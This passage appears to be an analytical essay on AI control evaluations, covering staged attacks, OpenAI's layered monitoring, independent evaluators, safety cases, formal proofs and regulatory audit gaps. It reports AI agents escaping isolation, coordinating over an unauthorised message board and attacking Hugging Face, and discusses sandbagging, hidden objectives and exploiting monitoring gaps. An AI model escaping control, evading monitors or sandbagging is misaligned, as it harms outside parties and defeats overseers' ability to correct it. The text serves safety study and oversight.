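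One successful attack would be much more informative. It has a 10% chance under the worse protocol and a 1.6% chance under the better one, so the probability that the worse protocol is in use should rise from 50% to 86%. Real incidents can therefore show that a safety figure is far too optimistic, but years without one do little to confirm a good figure.

To check a predicted attack success rate properly, evaluators need to know how many attacks took place, and the only practical way to know this is to stage them. Suppose a control evaluation predicts that 8% of attacks will succeed, and the evaluators stage 200 harmless attacks in the live system. If about 16 succeed, the prediction was accurate for those attacks. If 40 succeed, the real rate is 2.5 times the predicted one, and the evaluators can look for what differed between the test and the deployment. Staged attacks check only how well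 the result carries over to deployment, and can't show whether a scheming AI would have found a better attack.

### How OpenAI checks its monitoring

OpenAI described some checks of this kind in October 2026. Its monitoring system passes suspicious activity from lightweight automated detectors to more thorough automated reviewers and then to people. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists three ways to evaluate the system: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming. According to Business Standard, the tests included attempts by advanced AI agents to evade or disable the monitoring.

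In the most prominent test, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July incident with its new monitors running. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

An alert prevents harm only if someone acts on it in time. OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, according to Help Net Security. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says that the company can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of the order. If everyone had followed these rules in July, the agents would have stopped about an hour after escaping. That would have been early enough to protect Hugging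 Face, but too late to stop an attack that took 40 minutes. A control evaluation should therefore record how long each attack takes as well as whether the monitors catch it.

The replay is useful evidence that the new system would have caught this incident, but weaker evidence that it would catch the next one. OpenAI expanded the system after the incident, so it could have learned from the recording. The recorded agents also couldn't react to the new monitors, whereas a scheming AI that knew about them would take them into account when choosing its actions. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI noted that no independent validation had been published.

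OpenAI's monitors also faced a real test in September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is better evidence than the replay, because the monitors were working on new behaviour in a live system. But it is a single case, and it can't show how many escapes the monitors miss, because they report only the ones they catch.

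Random checks can help estimate how much a monitor misses. According to Diario TI, OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that its first detectors don't flag to the next layer of review. If the detectors clear a million actions and reviewers find two among the 50,000 they check that should have been flagged, the best estimate is that the detectors missed 40 in total. With only two found, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 144. If the reviewers recognise only half of the bad actions they see, the estimate and both ends of the range double.

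Monitoring coverage matters as much as accuracy. OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model. For some less capable models, it monitors only most of the workloads, as Diario TI also reports. A small gap would matter little if misbehaviour were accidental, because the monitors could see most of it. But a scheming AI that knew about the gap could save its attacks for the unmonitored work.

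Monitoring on this scale also reduces usefulness. Help Net Security reports that it takes additional computing power, estimated at 20% of what the monitored models use. A control evaluation that measured usefulness only by the quality of the model's work would not count this additional computing power.

### Different safeguards at different stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes several layers of protection: alignment, isolated environments, safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring. The company applies them from training through public release and red-teams them continuously. According to IT之家, the July incident had persuaded OpenAI that it couldn't rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models.

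The balance between OpenAI's layers of protection changes as a model moves from research to internal use. During research, OpenAI keeps frontier models in environments without access to the live internet. Once employees start to use a model internally, they can give it access to more of the internet, the company's messages and its code, and OpenAI relies more on alignment, monitoring and safeguards built into its systems. A safety figure from the research stage therefore doesn't apply to internal use, even for the same model, so each stage needs its own design basis and evaluation.

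A control evaluation does not count a model's alignment as a source of safety. If a developer gives a model more access because it trusts the model's alignment, the control evaluation results may get worse while the developer's estimate of overall risk stays the same. The developer would then have less protection if it were wrong about the model's alignment.

Continuous red-teaming keeps results current but makes them harder to compare, so the developer needs to record which versions of the model and safeguards each attack was run against.

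### What outsiders could examine

Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, but outsiders have had some access. Between February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The main conclusion, as summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without people knowing.

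METR and Redwood Research then investigated the July incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack that lasted several days. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, examining events from 26 June to 13 July. A test lasting a few hours could easily have ended before any such coordination developed.

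They published their report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed some things.

Critics disputed whether the investigation was independent. One objected that OpenAI could remove material from the report, and could end the arrangement or refuse future access if it disliked the conclusions. Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. This answers the worry about deletions, at least for readers who trust the investigators, but the investigators still have an incentive to stay on good terms with a company that controls their access.

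Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside the company for longer periods. Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and will be able to observe training and talk to staff. Such access would help establish whether test results hold in deployment, because an evaluator could check that the safeguards in daily use are the ones the red team tested.

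Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for access, reporting and funding are not yet settled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

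An evaluator's independence depends on more than money. METR wasn't paid for its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. A financially independent evaluator may also see only what the company chooses to show. Tom's Guide argues that evaluators should be able to tell the public what they couldn't check. In a control evaluation, this would include any safeguard whose settings they couldn't verify themselves.

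OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside organisations. ITPro reports that Apollo Research will study whether selected models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's existing safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Apollo's work is the closest to a control evaluation. Its results would be most informative if Apollo could stage attacks in the live system and count how many the safeguards missed, instead of only studying behaviour the safeguards had already flagged.

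Outsiders can also assess developers without special access. GuideLight's August 2026 grades are based on the practices that developers publish, and don't measure safety. A developer could earn credit for a detailed monitoring policy even if its monitors missed half of all attacks, or score badly despite excellent monitors because it had published little about them. A better grade from one year to the next is therefore evidence of better published practices, but it doesn't show that the measured failure rate fell.

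## Can a control evaluation certify complete control?

A control evaluation can show that a system is not under complete control, but it can't show that one is. Complete control is a claim about everything the AI could do under every condition of use, while an evaluation tests only some behaviours under some conditions:

Complete control: for every behaviour b and every condition c, no unacceptable outcome

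Clean evaluation: for the n pairs of b and c that the red team tried, no unacceptable outcome

A single success by the red team identifies a pair that makes the first statement false, but a failure rules out only one pair, and there are far too many to rule out one at a time. An AI that makes 50 yes-or-no decisions in a row can behave in more than 10^15 ways. Testing all of them at a million per second would take about 36 years. A language model that picks 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can write about 10^470 different texts.

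Kaur estimates that if a red team's procedure mistakenly reports a success 1% of the time, a reproduced success makes the odds that the system can produce the harm at all about 100 times higher, while a failure hardly changes them.

An AI's failure on a test can also reflect the evaluators' methods more than the AI's abilities. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a certain class of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them over several attempts. The 5% was a lower limit on what the model could do, and the original test didn't show how much higher the true figure was.

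A successful red-team attack is not fully conclusive either, because it may have exploited a bug that exists only in the test or used an advantage that the AI could never have. But checking whether one attack would work in real use is manageable, unlike checking every possible attack.

### The claim an evaluation can support

An evaluation can support a conditional claim of this form:

If this model works under this protocol, within its design basis, and tries to cause outcome X, the probability that it ever succeeds is at most u.

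Kaur lists three requirements for using any test to infer how a system will perform in real use: the test needs enough trials, its inputs have to represent the real ones, and the system's good performance has to extend beyond the items tested. A control evaluation needs more, because the model might be trying to mislead the evaluators and because the result depends on the safeguards as well as the model.

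| Premise | Where the evidence for it comes from |
|---|---|
| The proxy bad outcomes cover every way the AI could cause X | Analysis of threats, review by outside experts |
| The red team is competitive | Several independent red teams, training against sandbagging |
| The evaluators recognise successful attacks | Planted attacks |
| The trials are numerous enough and don't share a hidden cause | The design of the study |
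| Real use stays within the design basis | Usage records, automatic limits |
| The safeguards work in use as they did in the test | Staged attacks, checks on settings |

The evaluation supplies u, but most of the evidence for the premises has to come from elsewhere, and doubts about them can easily matter more than u does. Suppose a developer's evaluation gives a u of 1%, and the developer is 95% sure of each of the six premises. If the premises are independent, there is a 74% chance that all of them hold. If any premise fails, the developer assumes the worst case, in which the AI succeeds 50% of the time, as it would with no protocol. The overall limit is then 0.74 × 1% + 0.26 × 50%, or about 14%.

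Running enough extra trials to bring u down to 0.1% would lower this only to about 13%. Becoming 99% sure of each premise would lower it to about 4%.

In 2024 Redwood's researchers similarly guessed that good control evaluations might reduce the risk of an AI takeover, given that the AI is scheming, to about 10%. A 10% risk is far from complete control, but if a scheming AI would otherwise succeed half the time, the reduction would remove four-fifths of the risk.

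### How a safety case joins the result to other evidence

Safety cases, which come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, don't aim to establish complete control. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) asks only that a system be acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the risk isn't unacceptable. Someone therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable before anyone can judge a safety case.

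*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu et al., 2026) describes the usual format of a safety case as claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "a scheming agent would corrupt our training data in fewer than 1% of attempts". Evidence establishes facts, such as the results of 299 trials without a success. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. In a control safety case, the six premises belong in the argument, and each becomes a smaller claim that needs its own evidence.

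A control evaluation supports only one of the arguments a developer might use. Besides the two arguments from inability, Balesni and colleagues allow evidence that the AI is aligned, but only as support, because they consider the science too immature to rely on more heavily. They also think a comprehensive case would very likely need other assurances, such as checks on the security of the model's weights and protection for whistleblowers.

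A second safety argument adds confidence only to the extent that it can hold when the first fails. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that its model is too weak to do serious harm, and 90% confident that the protocol would stop it anyway. If the two arguments are independent, there is a 1% chance that both are wrong. But both depend on the model showing its full ability in tests. If there is an 8% chance that it is sandbagging well enough to invalidate both, the chance that both are wrong is at least 8%. A well-made safety case shows this dependence by listing the shared premise under both arguments.

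Safety cases for AI also go out of date faster than conventional ones. Lee and colleagues explain that in conventional engineering, once engineers have checked a system against fixed requirements, the justification changes little until the design does. An AI's abilities become known only after training and can change with further training or new tools. A company that builds on another company's model may not know when the model has changed. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that developers update the safety case with every round of testing, and that outside bodies check it and keep a register of approved versions.

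### Judgement calls and a shrinking margin

Joshua Clymer, who described the work for Redwood Research, concluded from sketching a control safety case that evaluators rely on judgement at every step. For example, they must decide how far the red team may modify the model and how to turn the team's score into an estimate of risk.

These judgements matter less when the AI is far from being able to beat the safeguards, because even a large error wouldn't change the conclusion. Clymer warns that control may not justify high confidence once the AI gets closer to that point. He suspects that people regarded control as an especially solid argument mostly because models at the time were so bad at programming. Models have become much better at it since then.

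He also saw some reason for optimism in the limited time an untrusted AI has to work on its plans, which is part of what makes control feasible. Developers can reduce this time by resetting the AI regularly, restricting communication between copies and dividing up the work. These limits also help evaluators, since an AI with less time and fewer contacts has fewer possible behaviours for the test to miss.

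Clymer still thinks safety cases are the best way he has found to make progress on how to evaluate safety. He wants at least one person at every frontier AI company and relevant government institution to think through the details, or to work closely with someone who does. But he doubted that regulators would come to require safety cases.

### OpenAI's proposals

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. It acknowledges that an AI safety case is hard to make as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

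Several senior managers would review the documentation, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. The managers responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, which gives them a reason to take it seriously. But all the reviewers the report lists, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, work for the company.

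The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment. They would have developers track whether models recognise tests, and set levels at which such recognition blocks further progress. This matters because a clean result may mean little if the model recognised the test. A safety case for training still can't replace one for deployment, where the AI does different work and has different opportunities.

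In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wasn't sure the proposal would be enough, but thought it would be far ahead of existing practice if OpenAI fully implemented it. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions.

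InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, a Greek news report from December 2026, describes a later proposal in which OpenAI's leaders went further. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared standards under which companies show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set capability level. They also want limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, because they think even a fully aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing. Such limits would preserve the margin that Clymer worries about losing.

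The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. It would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at defeating safeguards without crossing a limit.

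### Would a mathematical proof do better?

Some researchers want a firmer guarantee than any test can give. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes combining a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world with a mathematical specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a probability, such as less than a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the specification.

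A proof can cover every case at once. For example, a short program can sit between an AI and a pump whose speed the AI sets. The program passes on any number from 0 to 60 and replaces any other number with the nearer limit. A line of algebra proves that the program never sends a number above 60, whatever the AI does. Testing individual numbers, even for years, would not establish this as firmly.

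But the proof is only about the number. It doesn't cover a pump that someone has wired incorrectly, or an operator whom the AI persuades to remove the program. This is the main objection to the programme as a way of achieving complete control. A guarantee about the real world is only as good as the world model:

real risk ≤ δ + e

Here δ is the proved limit on the risk within the world model, and e is the largest possible difference between the model's probability for any event and the real probability. If δ is one in a million and e is 2%, the proof guarantees only that the real risk is at most about 2%. To estimate e, developers have to compare the model with the world, which brings back the problem of sampling. A low average error isn't enough, because a scheming AI would look for situations where the model is wrong.

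Writing the specification is difficult too. "The AI never manipulates anyone" is harder to state precisely than "the AI never gains access to its own weights." Lee and colleagues note that proofs were useful in conventional safety cases because engineers built systems to precise specifications, and the same inputs produced the same outputs. Developers instead train a language model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and discover afterwards what it can do.

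Supporters of the programme can answer that a world model doesn't have to describe everything. It can allow for many possible responses from the world, and developers can begin with narrow tasks where the physics is well understood. These choices make a proof more plausible, but the guarantee then covers less than complete control of a general-purpose AI.

Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) make a different argument in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They argue that no program could decide, for every possible program, whether it will harm people. The argument relies on Alan Turing's proof in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. It has four steps:

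1. Suppose someone has a perfect harm-checker, which always says correctly whether a program will cause harm.
2. Take any program T, and write a new program that runs T in a harmless simulation and does something harmful if T stops.
3. The new program causes harm exactly when T stops, so the harm-checker's answer also reveals whether T stops.
4. Turing proved that nothing can reveal this for every T, so the perfect harm-checker can't exist.

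This rules out a single procedure that is right about all programs, but not a proof about a particular program, such as the one that limits the pump. A checker that sometimes answers "don't know" is also possible, and a cautious developer could refuse to run any program that gets this answer.

The argument also doesn't apply to a program that has to stop within a fixed number of steps, since a checker can simulate the whole run. Strictly speaking, it doesn't apply to any real computer, because they all have finite memory. But this is little help in practice, since a memory of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

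Proof is probably most practical for the safeguards, because people write them and can keep them small. In 2009 researchers proved that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C code, behaves as its specification requires. The proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that the compiler translated the code faithfully. A similar proof about the software that isolates an AI would strengthen one premise of a control safety case. It wouldn't have helped in the 2026 tests whose operators wrongly believed that the AI had no internet connection, because the system's connections would have been among the proof's assumptions.

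### Harm from an AI that isn't scheming

Even a perfect defence against scheming would leave other ways for AI to cause a disaster. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that control research has little effect on the total risk, because scheming by the first very powerful AIs accounts for only a small part of it. He worries more that developers will ask those AIs how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, get research that looks sound but isn't, and rely on it to build a superintelligence they can't control.

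One reason to expect this is that safety research is hard to check. A reply in the discussion of *The Case Against AI Control Research* argues that evaluators have predictable biases in such fields, so training will reward work that appeals to those biases over work that is correct. AI could then make breakthroughs in mathematics, where people can verify the answers, and still produce poor safety research.

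Neither the usefulness score nor the safety score from a control evaluation would show that reviewers are approving wrong research. In a made-up example, reviewers approve 92 of an honest AI's 100 research reports without the protocol and 90 with it, so usefulness is 90/92, or 0.98. If 40 of the approved reports are wrong in both cases, counting only the correct ones gives 50/52, or 0.96. The two ratios are nearly equal, although almost half of the approved research is wrong. The errors don't affect the safety score either, because the AI never attacked.

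Buck Shlegeris replied that Wentworth had described the main limitations of control reasonably well, but hadn't shown that it should receive less than, say, 20% of safety research effort. He considers it robustly good to stop early scheming AIs from escaping or sabotaging research on a massive scale. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they had identified their real disagreement without debating it. Shlegeris expects scheming to be likely and hard to fix compared with other problems, and Wentworth expects the opposite.

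Another participant in the discussion illustrated the dispute with invented numbers: a 10% risk from early AI and a 99% risk from later superintelligence, which leave a 0.9% chance of surviving both. In this example, spending a billion dollars on control halves the first risk and raises the chance of survival to 0.95%, while spending it on alignment lowers the second risk to 98% and raises the chance to 1.8%. The participant concluded that both were worth the money, although alignment gains 18 times as much. The calculation assumes that a billion dollars roughly doubles the odds of surviving either stage. On that assumption, money always helps more in the riskier stage, which brings the argument back to the point that Wentworth and Shlegeris hadn't debated.

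The two problems overlap more than the dispute suggests. Control researchers consider getting useful research out of a scheming AI part of their subject, although they have mostly studied sudden catastrophes because these are technically simpler. A scheming AI could deliberately submit any flawed report that an honest AI might write by mistake, so a protocol that caught all deliberate sabotage of research would also catch the honest mistakes.

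To test such a protocol, evaluators would need to know which reports were flawed, and Wentworth argues that people often can't tell. Rejecting flawed reports also doesn't produce good research. One control researcher wrote in the same discussion that control isn't a complete plan, and another hopes to rely on it only until developers have trustworthy AIs that can take over safety research without being superintelligent.

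### What the law asks for and what a test can establish

Regulators can face the same limits when they ask for evidence of safety. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that recent AI rules call for evidence of properties such as the absence of hidden objectives. Most tests only measure a model's behaviour, and a model that hides an objective throughout a test produces the same results as one that never had it.

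They define the "audit gap" as the difference between the access to a model that a rule's accepted evidence assumes and the access that independent evaluators can usually get. Their scale of access starts with observing the model's behaviour, then adds documents, partial access to the model's internal workings, full access to them, and finally access embedded in the state. They rate a gap amber if special access arrangements could close it, and red if closing it would take access that nobody yet provides at scale. Each of the seven main cases they examined had a gap for at least one of its claims. They rated California's law on frontier AI red and the EU's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models amber.

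Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that these ratings involve judgement about what evaluators should be able to obtain. They checked only four of the 21 instruments in their full list against the original legal text, but those four included the Californian and EU rules.

Control evaluations avoid part of the gap because they assume that the model has hidden objectives and test what would happen. Seth and Sankarapu accept that control can limit risk as long as the protocol holds, but point out that laws often concern the model itself. The gap returns with the premise of red-team competitiveness, which requires evaluators to believe that the model isn't hiding its abilities. This is another claim that something they can't observe directly is absent.

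Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to add evidence from inside the model. In one experiment they cite, detectors that read a model's internal activity caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. That would be valuable evidence, but the detectors still missed some deception, and a developer could train a model to avoid triggering them. Seth and Sankarapu recognise this danger and propose combining three kinds of internal evidence. They think governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support if evaluators can't reproduce such evidence reliably.

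| What a rule might ask for | What a control evaluation can contribute |
|---|---|
| A record of adversarial testing | The record itself |
| Evidence that an AI can defeat certain safeguards | Proof, if the red team succeeds and others can reproduce it |
| A limit on the risk in a stated deployment | Support, if the six premises hold |
| The absence of hidden objectives | Almost nothing |
| Complete control | Disproof, but never proof |

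The EU's duty belongs in the first row. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce those risks. A control evaluation is one way to do this, and a developer can meet the duty even if its red team succeeds, provided it deals with the risks the test reveals. Seth and Sankarapu's amber rating concerns whether outsiders could verify the evidence, not whether the developer has complied.

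*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) finds that the Act calls for audits but offers little guidance on which parts of a system to examine, who should take part and what they should evaluate. A control audit that examined only the model would miss the monitors, reviewers and access limits that determine the result.

Some companies already apply these rules to the kind of risk that control evaluations measure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses risk under the EU and Californian laws. It covers released models and, in some cases, models used internally that might get around oversight.

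The same distinctions apply to any law that relies on outside auditors, including Illinois's audit law, which isn't among Seth and Sankarapu's seven main cases. An auditor can establish that a developer ran the tests it promised, on the model it named, with the safeguards it described. With enough access, the auditor can also check some of the six premises, for example by planting attacks to see whether the evaluators notice them. But no auditor can establish from those tests that the model has no hidden objectives or that no attack would work.

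Accountants call a version of this problem the expectation gap, the difference between what auditors can verify and what readers of financial statements assume they have verified. An AI auditor could narrow this gap by listing the premises of the safety claim and stating which they checked, which they accepted on the developer's word, and which nobody could check.
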